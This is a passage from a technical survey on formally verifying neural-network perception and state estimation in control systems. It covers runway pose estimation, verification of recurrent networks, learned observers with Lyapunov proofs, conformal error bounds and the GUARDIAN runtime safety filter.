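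The simulation used 100 random poses during a landing, with images of 200 by 200 pixels and three kinds of runway marking. The table gives averages, except for the preparation time and the number of boxes.

| Marking | Preparation | Boxes | Boxes left for an image | Time per image | Share of all poses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits "30" | 1.86 hours | 5,979 | 41.6 | 2.8 s | 0.16% |
| Letter R | 0.53 hours | 3,966 | 28.5 | 2.1 s | 0.30% |
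| Stripes | 0.17 hours | 1,405 | 30.8 | 2.1 s | 0.64% |

The set contained the true pose every time. The percentages in the last column are six-dimensional volumes, so a small percentage can still mean a wide range in each dimension. A box 34 percent as wide as the full range in each dimension has 0.16 percent of the volume. One of the ranges is 300 long, presumably in metres, so an average result could still leave the distance uncertain by about 100 metres. The results vary a lot, and most are probably much tighter than the average. The results are best close to the runway, where the marking fills more of the image.

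At 25 metres per second, the speed in *NNLander-VeriF*, an aircraft flies 50 to 70 metres while the program processes one image. Ladner and colleagues expect that replacing their MATLAB code and using a graphics processor would make the program much faster. Their experiments treat each image separately, but they suggest passing the result to an estimator that works with sets of states instead of single values. It would predict where the aircraft can be, then keep only the states that agree with the new image.

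In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) return to a trained network, which only has to run once per image during operation. They use the geometric model to generate the network's training images and to prove a limit on its error, including for images outside the training data. A certified detector first finds the target among other objects. These guarantees go further than the usual proofs about learned detectors and pose estimators, which, according to Ladner and colleagues, cover only small changes to given images.

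A complete landing also involves the aircraft's motion. *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2024) used a reachability tool called Verse to verify that a small vertical-landing aircraft lands within its pad and avoids obstacles. One of the paper's scenarios includes detecting the pad by camera. Some instances did not match how the real vehicle behaves, so the analysts removed them by hand.

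### Fog, glare and worn markings

The geometric model contains only the runway and an ideal camera. *NNLander-VeriF* assumes an image without noise and lists this as a limitation. Later methods allow some noise, under conditions that a real landing approach may not meet.

The 2023 filter tolerates other objects as long as they don't look like a runway or touch the pixels around the target runway. Santa Cruz and Shoukry argue that other objects are less likely to resemble a more intricate target by chance. That is reasonable for clutter, but an airport with two parallel runways could violate the condition because the second runway looks like the first.

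Ladner and colleagues instead set a limit on how many pixels can be wrong. They tested their method on 138 real images of a road-vehicle sign, with the limit at 1 percent of the image, or 3,072 pixels. The computed set contained the true pose for all 138 images, but they chose the limit based on the noise in their recordings, so the guarantee holds for a new image only if it is no noisier. A patch of glare 56 pixels square would exceed the limit.

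Even within the limit, noise may only add pixels or remove them from the inside of the target, and the pixels along its edges must stay on. Ladner and colleagues justify this assumption by the event-based camera's ability to detect edges, and leave weather to future work. Fog, snow or tyre rubber over the paint could still erase part of an edge. Santa Cruz and colleagues also restrict their guarantee to poses from which the target is fully visible, and exclude orientations that a symmetrical target would make ambiguous.

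Small errors in the camera or the markings are easier to include. Ladner and colleagues can replace the focal length or the position of a painted corner with a range of values, though this makes the resulting set larger. A lens that bends straight lines is harder to include because the model assumes that the edges of a marking remain straight in the image.

The method can sometimes detect a false assumption. If all the assumptions hold, the computed set always contains the true pose, so an empty set proves that at least one of them is false. But a non-empty set doesn't prove that they all hold. If someone repainted the marking 50 metres further along the runway, for example, the image would still be clear, and the method would return a small set of poses in the wrong place.

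## Estimators that are themselves networks: recurrent networks and learned observers

The landing methods estimate a pose from one image at a time. The aerial tracker uses a Kalman filter to retain information from past images, and a proof can use the filter's formulas directly. Engineers can also train a network to retain this information, but a verifier must then analyze a memory whose contents have no stated meaning and whose update rule was learned in training.

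### Unrolling a network with memory

A recurrent neural network feeds some of its values back into itself at the next step. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, explain the problem with a network that has a single neuron with memory:

hₜ = ReLU(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), with h₀ = 0

Inputs of 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 produce the outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0. The specification is that the output stays below 16 for five steps if every input lies between −3 and 3. This holds because each step adds at most 3.

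An ordinary verifier can check this after unrolling the network. Unrolling makes five copies of the network, one per step, and passes each copy's memory to the next. The result has five inputs and no memory, and computes exactly the same outputs. Unrolling T steps produces a network T times as deep. The question is therefore decidable for any fixed T, but the worst-case effort grows exponentially with T.

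The bounds also get looser as T grows. Suppose a network contains two copies of the neuron above, gives both the same inputs and outputs their difference, which is always 0. Interval arithmetic ignores the shared history, so at step t it bounds each neuron by [0, 3t] and their difference by [−3t, 3t]. Linear bounds loosen less, but the unrolled network can have T times as many undecided neurons, which make the bounds looser.

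### Invariants

An invariant is a statement that holds at the start and, if it holds at one step, also holds at the next. For the single neuron, Jacoby and colleagues use the statement that the memory at step t is at most 3(t − 1). At step 1 the memory is 0, so the statement holds. If it holds at step t, the neuron's new value is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t. That value is the memory at step t + 1, so the statement holds there too. The output is therefore at most 15 during the first five steps.

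A verifier can check both parts on a single copy of the network. It treats the memory as an extra input that can take any value the invariant allows, and adds one more input for the time t. The network stays almost the same size whether the horizon is 5 steps or 500.

The hard part is finding a suitable invariant. Jacoby and colleagues point out that this is typically undecidable for general programs, so their tool, RnnVerify, searches only for bounds proportional to t − 1. If several neurons share their memories, changing the bound on one can invalidate the bounds on the others, so the tool uses an optimisation program to find bounds for a whole layer together.

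Bounds of this form suit a memory that keeps growing, but many memories fade. If the neuron instead computes ReLU(0.5 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), its output never reaches 6. The best bound on the memory proportional to t − 1 is still 3(t − 1), because the first input alone can raise the memory to 3. At step 20, this bound allows an output of 31.5. A constant bound of 6 on the memory is much tighter at that step. It is also an invariant, because 0.5 · 6 + 3 = 6, so it holds however long the network runs.

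### Speaker recognition as a test case

Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify on six networks that identify which of 20 people is speaking. Each has about 220 neurons, of which 2 to 8 have memory. They chose 25 random inputs, repeated each one unchanged for 2 to 20 steps, and asked whether alterations of up to 0.01 at every step could make the network rank the second-placed speaker above the first. This gave 2,850 queries.

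RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the 2,850 queries, or 67 percent, in a median time of 5.4 seconds. The longest query took 95 minutes. It left the other 931 undecided, and it proved a smaller share of queries as the horizon grew. Jacoby and colleagues attribute this decline to the form of the invariants, whose bounds keep growing while the neurons' values mostly do not. On a smaller network, RnnVerify proved a query over 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify, an earlier tool that unrolls the network, had not finished after 24 hours.

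*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) instead computes the set of values the memory can have after each step, represented as star sets, which are shapes described by linear constraints. A ReLU whose input could be positive or negative splits a star set in two, one for each side of zero, so the result is exact. But with n memory units and p outputs, there may be up to 2^(Tn+p) sets after T steps.

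The actual number of sets depends heavily on the input. On the smaller network, some inputs needed only one set even at 20 steps. The worst input needed 3 sets at 5 steps, 34 at 10, 377 at 15 and 4,181 at 20, and its running time rose from 0.05 to 378 seconds. These counts are Fibonacci numbers, which grow by about 62 percent per step. If the pattern continued, the same input would need about 63 million sets at 40 steps.

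A faster version encloses each undecided ReLU in a triangle and keeps one set instead of splitting, which makes it sound but not complete. The table compares it with RnnVerify at 20 steps; Tran and colleagues measured both. Each network has 25 queries, and the times are averages.

| Memory units (first + second layer) | RnnVerify: proved | Time | Star sets without splitting: proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
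| 2 | 25 | 5.0 s | 23 | 0.1 s |
| 2 + 2 | 25 | 8.3 s | 9 | 92 s |
| 4 | 12 | 151 s | 25 | 0.1 s |
| 4 + 2 | 15 | 14 s | 18 | 14 s |
| 4 + 4 | 8 | 2.6 s | 21 | 509 s |
| 8 | 2 | 14 s | 17 | 11 s |

The star method proved 2,463 of the 2,850 queries. Tran and colleagues compare this with 2,191 for RnnVerify, but the results that Jacoby and colleagues list add up to 1,919, and the two papers' results match at the four horizons that both report in detail. The star method's advantage may therefore be larger than Tran and colleagues claim.

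The two papers also contradict each other. Jacoby and colleagues reported that the smaller network was robust at all 25 inputs for every horizon up to 20, and RNSVerify gave the same result. Using the exact method, Tran and colleagues found counterexamples for 12 of the 25 inputs at 20 steps. Different specifications may explain some of these counterexamples, because Jacoby and colleagues checked only whether the second-placed speaker could win, while Tran and colleagues checked every other speaker. But when Tran and colleagues raised the permitted alteration from 0.01 to 1, RnnVerify still returned a result of robust for all 25 inputs. That is hard to believe of a network with counterexamples at 0.01, and suggests a fault in the tool or in how they ran it. Until someone finds the cause, RnnVerify's proofs need independent confirmation.

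Both sets of results are far from a working sensor, and none of these networks estimates a physical state. Speech software often takes a step every 10 milliseconds, so 20 steps would cover a fifth of a second, and a real voice doesn't repeat the same input.

### Recurrent networks in a closed loop

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) analyses a closed loop in which the controller and the controlled system are both recurrent networks. It represents all possible pairs of starting state and state at step t as one hybrid zonotope, which is a zonotope with additional variables that can only be −1 or 1. Restricting the starting state to a given set gives the states the system can reach at step t. Restricting the state at step t to a given set, such as the unsafe states, gives the starting states that lead there.

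Each undecided ReLU adds one of these two-valued variables, four continuous ones and three equations. A thousand undecided ReLUs therefore add a thousand two-valued variables, whereas splitting could produce up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ star sets. The worst case is still exponential, because a solver checking whether the set contains an unsafe state may still need to try many combinations of values. Zhang and Xu say their method avoids unrolling, but the description of the set still grows with the number of steps.

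To limit computation, a user can choose how many neurons to represent exactly. The method encloses the others in triangles, starting with those whose triangles are smallest. If a neuron's input ranges from −l to u, the triangle's area is lu/2. An input between −1 and 1 gives an area of 0.5, while one between −0.1 and 4 gives 0.2, so the method would enclose the second neuron first even though its input range is about twice as wide.

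Zhang and Xu illustrate this over five steps with a network of 10 hidden neurons that imitates an object moving in a straight line under a controller. The sets are exact for the network but not for the object it imitates.

### Learned observers and a proof without a horizon

In control engineering, an observer is a procedure that estimates a state from partial measurements. It resembles a Kalman filter but doesn't need to calculate a covariance. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train an observer and a controller together and prove that they bring the system to its goal. Their observer computes

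x̂ₜ₊₁ = f(x̂ₜ, uₜ) + φ(x̂ₜ, yₜ − h(x̂ₜ)) − φ(x̂ₜ, 0)

Here x̂ is the estimate, u the control action, f the known model of motion, y the measurement and h the formula that gives the measurement for each state. The network φ replaces the Kalman gain and turns the innovation into a correction. If the innovation is zero, the two φ terms cancel and the observer follows the model.

The controller acts on the estimate, so a wrong estimate can push the system away from its goal. Take a cart that should stand at position 0. At each step it moves by u = −0.5x̂, and the observer corrects its prediction by half the gap between the measured and the estimated position. With e = x̂ − x for the estimation error, the cart and the error follow

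xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ − 0.5eₜ  and  eₜ₊₁ = 0.5eₜ

If the cart is already at 0 but the estimate is 1 metre too high, the controller moves the cart half a metre away. A proof that the distance to the goal always shrinks would fail here, because it doesn't. The proof needs a quantity that covers the position and the error together, such as V = x² + 2e². After one step,

Vₜ₊₁ = 0.25xₜ² − 0.5xₜeₜ + 0.75eₜ² ≤ 0.5xₜ² + eₜ² = 0.5Vₜ

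The inequality holds because −xe is never more than (x² + e²)/2. In the example, V falls from 2 to 0.75 although the cart moves away from its goal. The calculation covers one step from any state, so V at least halves at every step and is below a millionth of its starting value after 20 steps. Both the position and the error therefore approach zero.

A Lyapunov function such as V must be zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and it must shrink by at least a fixed share κ at each step.

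### The region in which the guarantee holds

For the cart the proof holds everywhere, but most systems have limits. A weak motor can't lift a pendulum that has already tipped too far. Yang and colleagues therefore choose a box B around the goal and a number ρ, and consider only the states in B where V is less than ρ. Writing q for the pair of state and error, they use α,β-CROWN to prove that for every q in B,

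V(q) ≥ ρ,  or  V(next q) ≤ (1 − κ) V(q) and the next q is in B

If the system starts in B with V below ρ, both conditions still hold one step later, so the same argument applies again. The set of states that meet both conditions is an invariant, like the bound of 6 on the fading memory.

Earlier methods required V to shrink throughout the box, but their guarantee covered only the largest set of the form "V is less than some number" that fits inside it. If V is the sum of the squared variables, this set is a ball, which covers 79 percent of the box in two dimensions but only 1.6 percent in eight. With the older requirement, Yang and colleagues always found counterexamples for their quadrotor during training.

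The table shows verification times for two of their systems, each with and without an observer.

| System | What the controller receives | Variables in the proof | Neurons in controller and observer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | exact state | 2 | 32 | 33 seconds |
| Pendulum | angle, without speed | 4 | 40 | 94 seconds |
| Quadrotor | exact state | 6 | 16 | 1.1 hours |
| Quadrotor | six lidar distances | 8 | 32 | 8.9 hours |

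The observer doubles the number of variables because the proof must include an estimation error for each state variable. The quadrotor moves in a vertical plane and has to hold a height of 1 metre. The lidar version leaves out the horizontal position to keep the proof at eight variables.

The regions are small. For the lidar version, the box allows the height to be off by 10 centimetres and its estimate by another 5. The pendulum's box reaches 72 degrees from upright, but its motor produces only a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal, so it can't hold the pendulum still beyond about 19 degrees. The guaranteed region must therefore exclude many states in the box.

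The proof also assumes that measurements are exact, nothing disturbs the motion, and the observer knows the true equations, so the only uncertainty is where the system starts. If the cart's sensor always reads 0.1 metres too high, the error settles at 0.1 metres and the cart stops 0.1 metres from its goal. No function can then prove that the cart reaches the goal, though it could still be proved that the cart stays close. The lidar needs no perception surrogate because a short formula gives each distance. Yang and colleagues leave images to future work.

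They also found a mistake in an earlier tool, which was supposed to verify a six-variable aircraft everywhere except in a tiny box around the goal. The program should have skipped states whose largest coordinate, in absolute value, was below 0.1, but it skipped those whose smallest was. With coordinates from −1 to 1, this left 47 percent of the region unchecked instead of the intended millionth, even if the solver worked perfectly. The developers corrected the program, but Yang and colleagues could not get the corrected version to train successfully on this aircraft.

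### Making these proofs cheaper

The annual verification competition has used problems of this kind as a benchmark called LSNC (Lyapunov-stable neural control). In the 2025 report by Kaulen and colleagues, the developers of α,β-CROWN say that a new technique, Clip-and-Verify, can reduce both the size of such problems and the total running time by more than half. This is their own figure, given as an example rather than an average.

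The verifier can discard the part of a region where a linear bound already proves the requirement. In the two-neuron example, the requirement was f(x) ≤ 0.6 for x from −1 to 1. With α = 0, the linear bound is 0.5x + 0.5, which is too high at x = 1 but proves the requirement for every x up to 0.2. The verifier can cut that part off and continue with the rest, instead of splitting the range in two. In the remaining part, the first neuron is always on, and a new linear bound of 0.5 completes the proof.

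Verification time also depends on the networks. Yang and colleagues train with a computationally light search for counterexamples and run the verifier only after training, while *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) uses branch and bound during training. The 2024 paper covers both learned observers and controllers that receive the exact state.

Halving the time would cut the quadrotor's 8.9 hours to about 4.5. But going from four to eight variables multiplied the time by about 340, though this compares two different systems. Faster bounds alone are therefore unlikely to make systems with dozens of variables manageable.

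### Kalman filters with a learned gain

KalmanNet keeps the Kalman filter's prediction and correction steps but computes the gain with a recurrent network. The network takes recent changes in the measurements and estimates as input, so the filter doesn't need the noise covariances Q and R. KalmanNet also doesn't calculate the covariance P, which the aerial tracker uses to set its gate and trigger its alarm.

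It is uncertain whether anyone has formally verified such a filter. Mehrfard, Duraisamy and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based State Estimation*, tested KalmanNet's accuracy on car radar data. They trained it on 5,003 recorded sequences, then used two further drives to compare it with a conventional method that combines weighted estimates from several Kalman filters, each with a different motion model. KalmanNet generally had larger and more erratic errors, even though nobody had tuned the conventional filter. They conclude that KalmanNet is not yet reliable enough for safety-critical use. The comparison covered only one trained network and two drives, which is too little to establish how good learned gains are in general.

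The methods in this section would be hard to apply to KalmanNet. In the radar test it had 88 memory values, compared with at most 8 in the speaker networks. A Lyapunov proof would need 100 variables (those 88, six state variables and six errors), compared with eight for the lidar quadrotor. KalmanNet's memory also consists of gated units, which multiply computed quantities and pass them through curved functions, so the exact methods for ReLU networks don't apply. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) extends star sets to another kind of gated network, but one that classifies sounds.

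A weaker proof may be enough. In the one-dimensional case from the tracker section, the error's recursion holds for any gain, including one that a network picks anew at each step. If the gain always lies between a positive number K₀ and 1, the error bound settles at no more than

E = ε + (1 − K₀) w̄ / K₀

where ε again limits the measurement error and w̄ the disturbance. With ε = 3 metres, w̄ = 0.1 metres and K₀ = 0.25, the bound is 3.3 metres. An engineer could guarantee the limits on the gain by clipping the network's output, without verifying the network at all. This doesn't carry over directly to filters with several state variables, because gains that would each be safe if held constant can make the error grow when the filter switches between them.

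## Error bounds measured from data, and checks made while the system runs

Bounds on a learned gain are of little use without ε, the bound on the measurement error. The tracker's filter and the perception contracts for taxiing also need such a bound. One way to get it is to measure the network's errors and calculate a bound that will hold for new errors with a stated probability. Another is to bound the error for each new camera image while the system runs.

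### From measured errors to a reachable set

The statistical route treats the network's output as the correct value plus an error. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, the closed loop is

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ),  yₖ = g(xₖ) + vₖ,  uₖ = h(yₖ)

where x is the state, f the known motion, g(x) the quantity the network should report, v its error and h the controller. The camera, the scene and the network now appear only through v. If |vₖ| ≤ C at every step, an ordinary closed-loop verifier can do the rest. Suppose a braking car is between 40 and 41 metres from the obstacle and C is 3 metres. The controller may then receive any reading from 37 to 44 metres, so the verifier bounds the braking over that range, computes the next set of states and repeats.

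Conformal prediction supplies C. Measure K errors on data that played no part in training, sort them from smallest to largest, and let C be the error in place p, where

p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

A new error then exceeds C with probability at most δ. For example, with 999 measured errors and δ = 0.05, C is the 950th smallest. Because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked with the other 999, it has a 95 percent chance of being among the first 950.

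This works for any network and any distribution of errors, but the old and new errors must be exchangeable, which means that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent errors recorded under the same conditions meet this requirement. The rule also needs enough data. If p comes out larger than K, no measured error is large enough to serve as the bound, and C is infinite. As Lindemann and colleagues show, a finite bound requires

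K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ

### Covering a whole run

An error bound that holds on one image with high probability gives a weaker guarantee over a whole run. Suppose a car captures 200 frames in 10 seconds, and the bound holds on each frame with a probability of 99.9 percent. By the union bound, the probability that it fails on at least one frame is at most the sum of the failure probabilities for each frame, which is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. The guarantee for the whole run is therefore only 80 percent. Guaranteeing 99 percent this way would allow each frame a failure probability of 0.01/200 = 0.00005, which requires at least 19,999 calibration samples.

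The union bound allows for any dependence between frames. If errors were independent, the error bound would hold throughout 82 percent of runs, only slightly more than the union bound guarantees. But a network misled by low sun tends to err in many frames of one run and none of the next. In the extreme case, all the failures fall in the same few runs, and the error bound holds throughout 99.9 percent of runs.

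A better method is to treat each run as a single sample and record only its largest error. δ is now 0.01, so 99 runs are enough. The frame-by-frame method needs 19,999 samples. The 99 runs contain almost that many frames (19,800), but neighbouring frames are too alike to count as separate samples, so to be safe, each sample would have to come from a different run.

With only 99 runs, C is the largest error in any of them, and the 99 percent is an average over all the calibration sets one might have collected. Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of true coverage for a single set. For 99 runs, it implies a 37 percent chance that the bound covers fewer than 99 percent of future runs, and a 14 percent chance that it covers fewer than 98 percent. Anyone who wants to be 95 percent confident of covering at least 99 percent needs 299 runs.

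### A controller changes its own data

Calibrating on whole runs also accounts for feedback within a run, where each error influences the next image, but the runs must come from the controller that will be used. Suppose a test driver recorded the calibration runs and always stopped at least 10 metres from the obstacle. If the automatic controller stops at 4 metres, its last images will be unlike any in the data, and the network's errors on them may be much larger than C.

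Retuning a controller has the same effect. An engineer who finds that C is too large for safety might make the car brake earlier. The car then passes through different combinations of distance and speed, so the old runs are no longer exchangeable with the new ones. Strictly, the engineer has to record new runs after every such change.

Both 2025 studies of state-dependent bounds therefore record all runs with the controller they verify. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* leaves data from other controllers to future work. The starting states also come from a single distribution, and the guarantee applies to a start drawn at random from it. The reachable sets include every allowed start, but the failure rate could exceed the stated one if the worst start were always chosen.

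Lindemann and colleagues describe ways to relax the assumption. If the new distribution is known to differ from the old by at most a certain amount, a stricter quantile restores the guarantee, though the bound may become infinite if the difference is large. Another method adjusts the bound as new errors come in and needs no assumption about their distribution. But its guarantee holds only on average over the long run, and each error has to be measured soon after it occurs, which is difficult for a car that has nothing more accurate than its camera to measure against.

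### Measuring the error after the filter

If a filter processes the readings, one can measure the error in the filter's estimate instead of the network's error. This avoids a weakness of the tracker's worst-case analysis, in which filtering could not reduce the error.

Suppose the simplest filter from that section has a constant gain of one quarter, no disturbances, and independent Gaussian measurement errors with a standard deviation of 3 metres. A bound on the errors in the raw readings must be about 12 metres to hold for all 200 frames with 99 percent probability. Passing this bound through the worst-case recursion still gives 12 metres. But the errors of the filter's estimate have a standard deviation of only 1.1 metres, so a bound measured directly on those errors would be about 4.6 metres. If the real errors persist instead of averaging out, the bound measured from the recorded runs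 will be larger.

However, the result holds only for this filter with these settings. The verifier no longer models how the filter works and allows the filter's error to change to any value within the bound at each step.

### Bounds that depend on the state

A single error bound must be large enough for the states where perception is worst, and the verifier then applies it to every state. The two 2025 studies instead divide the states into regions and give each region its own bound. For each region, they take each run's largest error inside that region and apply the quantile rule to these values. The regions' failure probabilities add up to the total allowed, so the union bound covers a few regions instead of every time step. If a total failure probability of 5 percent is split equally among seven regions, each region needs at least 139 runs. Separate bounds for 90 time steps would need at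 least 1,799.

A genetic algorithm chooses the boundaries between regions by combining and randomly altering candidate divisions and keeping the best. It favours divisions that give small error bounds in regions the system visits often and early, because an early overestimate has more time to grow. The studies use one set of runs to choose the regions and another to calculate the bounds.

The first study tests this on the mountain car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car must roll up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb the other. One network estimates the car's position on a track 1.8 units long from a grey image of 400 by 600 pixels. A second, small network controls the car using this estimate and the exact speed. The test images are blurred, unlike the training images. The table gives results over 90 steps at 95 percent confidence.

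| Error bound | Widest reachable set | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| Different at each time step | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 | 9,745 s |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

With a constant bound, the reachable set grows to about half the track. The optimised regions reduce it to an eighth of that size, but the computation takes five times as long, because a set that overlaps several regions splits into branches that the verifier must compute separately. The times are apparently averages over 200 slices of the starting range, so the last row represents about 290 hours of computation.

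The gain over the time-based method is less certain. That method used 100 runs to tune its bounds. In the later paper, using 200 runs shrinks its widest set from 0.225 to 0.177, which removes almost half of the state-dependent method's advantage. The set sizes summed over all 90 steps are 4.36 for the state-dependent method, which took 256 hours to compute, and 5.51 for the best time-based version, which took 48 hours.

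The later paper's other system is a one-tenth-scale model racing car that takes a corner using a laser scanner. A network estimates the car's position and heading relative to a reference path. A particle filter, which represents the estimate by 2,000 simulated guesses instead of a mean and covariance, then smooths the result. The study measures the error after this filter. Over 50 steps, or 5 seconds, and again at 95 percent, the verifier showed that the car stays at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls. With time-based bounds, the best distance was 19.99 centimetres, and the total area of the reachable sets was almost the same. Both methods took about 200 hours.

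State-dependent bounds help less here because most of the branching has another cause. The controller always steers fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of the estimated error. Whenever the bounds allow both signs, the verifier has to follow both turns. To keep the number of branches manageable, it encloses similar ones in a common set:

| Branches allowed per step | Verified distance from the walls | Time |
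|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.99 cm | 49 hours |
| 50 | 19.92 cm | 74 hours |
| 100 | 20.95 cm | 109 hours |
| 300 | 20.95 cm | 213 hours |

Beyond 100 branches, the extra time does not improve the safety result, because the car passes closest to the wall before the number of branches gets that large.

The error bounds behind the 20.95-centimetre result held in 97.5 percent of 2,000 further runs. The proof doesn't cover a run in which they fail, though such a run doesn't necessarily end in a collision.

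### Checking each image as it arrives

Runtime verification checks a system while it operates, using what has already happened. The tracker's alarm and the check on TaxiNet's outputs were simple cases. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) runs a network verifier at every step and sends the result to a safety filter, a program that passes on the controller's command if it is safe and replaces it otherwise. Unlike a Kalman filter, a safety filter does not estimate anything.

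The threat is an attacker who alters the camera image, changing each pixel by at most ε. Each step proceeds as follows:

1. The true image must lie within ε of the received one. The verifier computes linear bounds on the estimator's output for all such images, without splitting.
2. The program widens the resulting range by e, a limit on how wrong the estimator can be on unaltered images. The true state must lie in the resulting set X.
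3. The safety filter checks whether the controller's command would be safe from every state in X. If not, it chooses the command with the best worst case.

The third step relies on a function V, computed in advance. V(x) is at least zero if some sequence of commands can keep the system safe from x for ever, whatever the disturbances. The computation starts from c(x), which measures the distance to the nearest danger and is negative in unsafe states. For the taxiing aircraft it could be 10 − |p|, where p is the offset from the centreline. The computation then works backward by repeating

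V(x) ← min( c(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) )

in which the command u tries to keep the system safe and the disturbance d tries to push it out. During operation, the filter computes

Φ(u) = the smallest V(f(s, u, d)) for any state s in X and any disturbance d

and passes on the controller's command if Φ is at least zero. Otherwise it picks the u with the largest Φ.

### What happens when the bound is loose

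Verifiers often overestimate a network's range, so X may include states that are already unsafe. Rober and colleagues prove that the system can remain safe even then. Suppose some positions in X lie beyond the left edge of the safe region. The true position is unknown, but the true state was safe at the previous step and the filter kept it safe, so some command keeps it safe now. If turning right is better than turning left from every dangerous state in X, a full right turn is at least as good as that command, and the true state stays safe.

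The proof needs two assumptions for this. First, near the boundary of the safe region, the same direction of control must help from all neighbouring states, which engineers can check in advance. Second, the set X must be small enough that all its dangerous states lie in one such neighbourhood. This depends on the image, so the system has to check it during operation.

In a one-dimensional test, the system must stay between −1 and 1, and the guarantee holds as long as X lies entirely below 0.9899 or entirely above −0.9899. So X may extend past one edge of the safe range but not come close to both, because a command that moves the system away from one edge moves it towards the other. If X does come close to both, the filter still picks the command with the best worst case, but without a guarantee. A taxiing aircraft could stop instead, but an aircraft in flight would need another way to determine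 its position.

The proof also assumes that the equations of motion are known, that the system starts in a safe state, and that the bounds ε and e always hold. It covers only systems with a single control input, or systems that separate into single-input parts.

### GUARDIAN on the taxiing aircraft

Rober and colleagues tested GUARDIAN on the Cessna from the taxiing section, with the same small grey images and steering law. An attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.021, or about five of 256 grey levels, steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway. With GUARDIAN, the aircraft stayed on the runway. Computation took 0.032 seconds per step on an ordinary desktop processor, less than the 0.1 seconds each step lasted.

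Between 233 and 236 metres along the runway, X extended outside the safe region, and the filter responded with the sharpest possible right turn. In 100,000 sampled runs through the computed sets, the aircraft never left the runway. These runs test the filter's logic but not the estimator, because the program moved any sampled state that left X back into it.

In another test, a simulated vehicle with four state variables used a neural network to estimate its position and velocity from the last three sets of measured distances to four landmarks. A conventional safety filter, which assumes the estimate is correct, let some of the attacked vehicles leave the permitted area, whereas GUARDIAN kept all of them inside. Each step took only 0.0042 seconds, despite there being more state variables than in the taxiing test, because the network is smaller. When three of the landmarks lay roughly in a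 line, the same alteration of the measurements caused larger errors in some places. The verifier's bounds widened there, which automatically made the filter more conservative.

The one-dimensional test also compared GUARDIAN with three filters based on control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a system may approach the edge of its safe region. Two were more cautious than necessary, and the third let the system cross the edge. When the noise doubled, GUARDIAN still kept the system safe, while the others lost their guarantee or could not find a command. Rober and colleagues acknowledge that those filters were not designed to resist attacks.

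### The case for proving in advance, and against it

State-dependent error bounds don't require an image generator, so they avoid the computation it adds and the uncertainty about how well its images match the real scene. The mountain car's images have 240,000 values, 234 times as many as the grey images in the braking benchmark, but this doesn't affect verification time because the verifier doesn't process images. The errors can also be measured on images from the real camera.

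A defender of offline proof can reply that 95 percent is far too low for a car or an aircraft, and that the number of calibration runs needed grows quickly at higher levels. Guaranteeing a failure probability of at most one in a million per run takes at least 999,999 calibration runs, all under the conditions in which the system will operate. Once a surrogate exists, a proof that uses it needs no recorded runs, and it covers rare cases as well as common ones if the surrogate can produce them.

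GUARDIAN doesn't need a surrogate or a description of all possible images, because the verifier only has to consider the neighbourhood of the current image. But engineers can't use it to predict, before the first journey, how often the filter will intervene or whether the second assumption will fail at a bad moment. Larger networks also take longer to bound, and looser bounds make such a failure more likely. Computing V usually requires a grid over the states, so the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it did for the braking car.

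The hardest quantity to obtain is e, the estimator's error on unaltered images. Rober and colleagues expect engineers to determine and verify it after training. Conformal prediction could supply a value, but would make the whole guarantee probabilistic. Because the safety filter changes which states the aircraft visits, the calibration runs would also need the filter to be running, with a provisional e. If the measured bound were below that provisional value, the assumption would hold with the stated probability in normal operation, but not under attack, because an attacker can steer the aircraft towards states it rarely visits otherwise, where the estimator may be least accurate. A defence against attackers therefore needs a limit on e for every state they could bring about, which recorded runs cannot provide.

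## A bearing-life estimator and what aviation regulators ask for

Anyone who wants to put a neural network on an aircraft must persuade a regulator that the evidence for it is good enough. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace studied what formal methods could contribute, and published the results in April 2023 as *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*.

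The example is a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff on the ground use the estimate, so a bad one doesn't steer anything or change the next measurement. But the network makes repeated estimates for the same bearing, and these have to be consistent with each other.

### Properties of a single window

The network's input is a time window, a table X of measurements from several sensors, with one column for each successive time step. The input may also include the phase of flight, the mission and the environment. Engineers usually condense raw sensor data into condition indicators, which are numbers that track the part's wear, such as the strength of a vibration. At each time step, the oldest column leaves the table and a new one enters. Unlike a recurrent network, this one has no memory, so a reading no longer affects the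 output once it has left the window.

The output f(X) is the estimated remaining life. The network is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters all along the table to find patterns. Ordinary ReLU layers then combine the results. Collins also submitted three networks for this task to the annual verification competition. According to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022), the three networks have between 5,500 and 28,000 neurons, and Collins trained them on data from components that degraded in flight.

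The benchmark has three kinds of properties. Stability means that small changes to a recorded window X have little effect on the estimate. For a chosen set S of table entries, it requires

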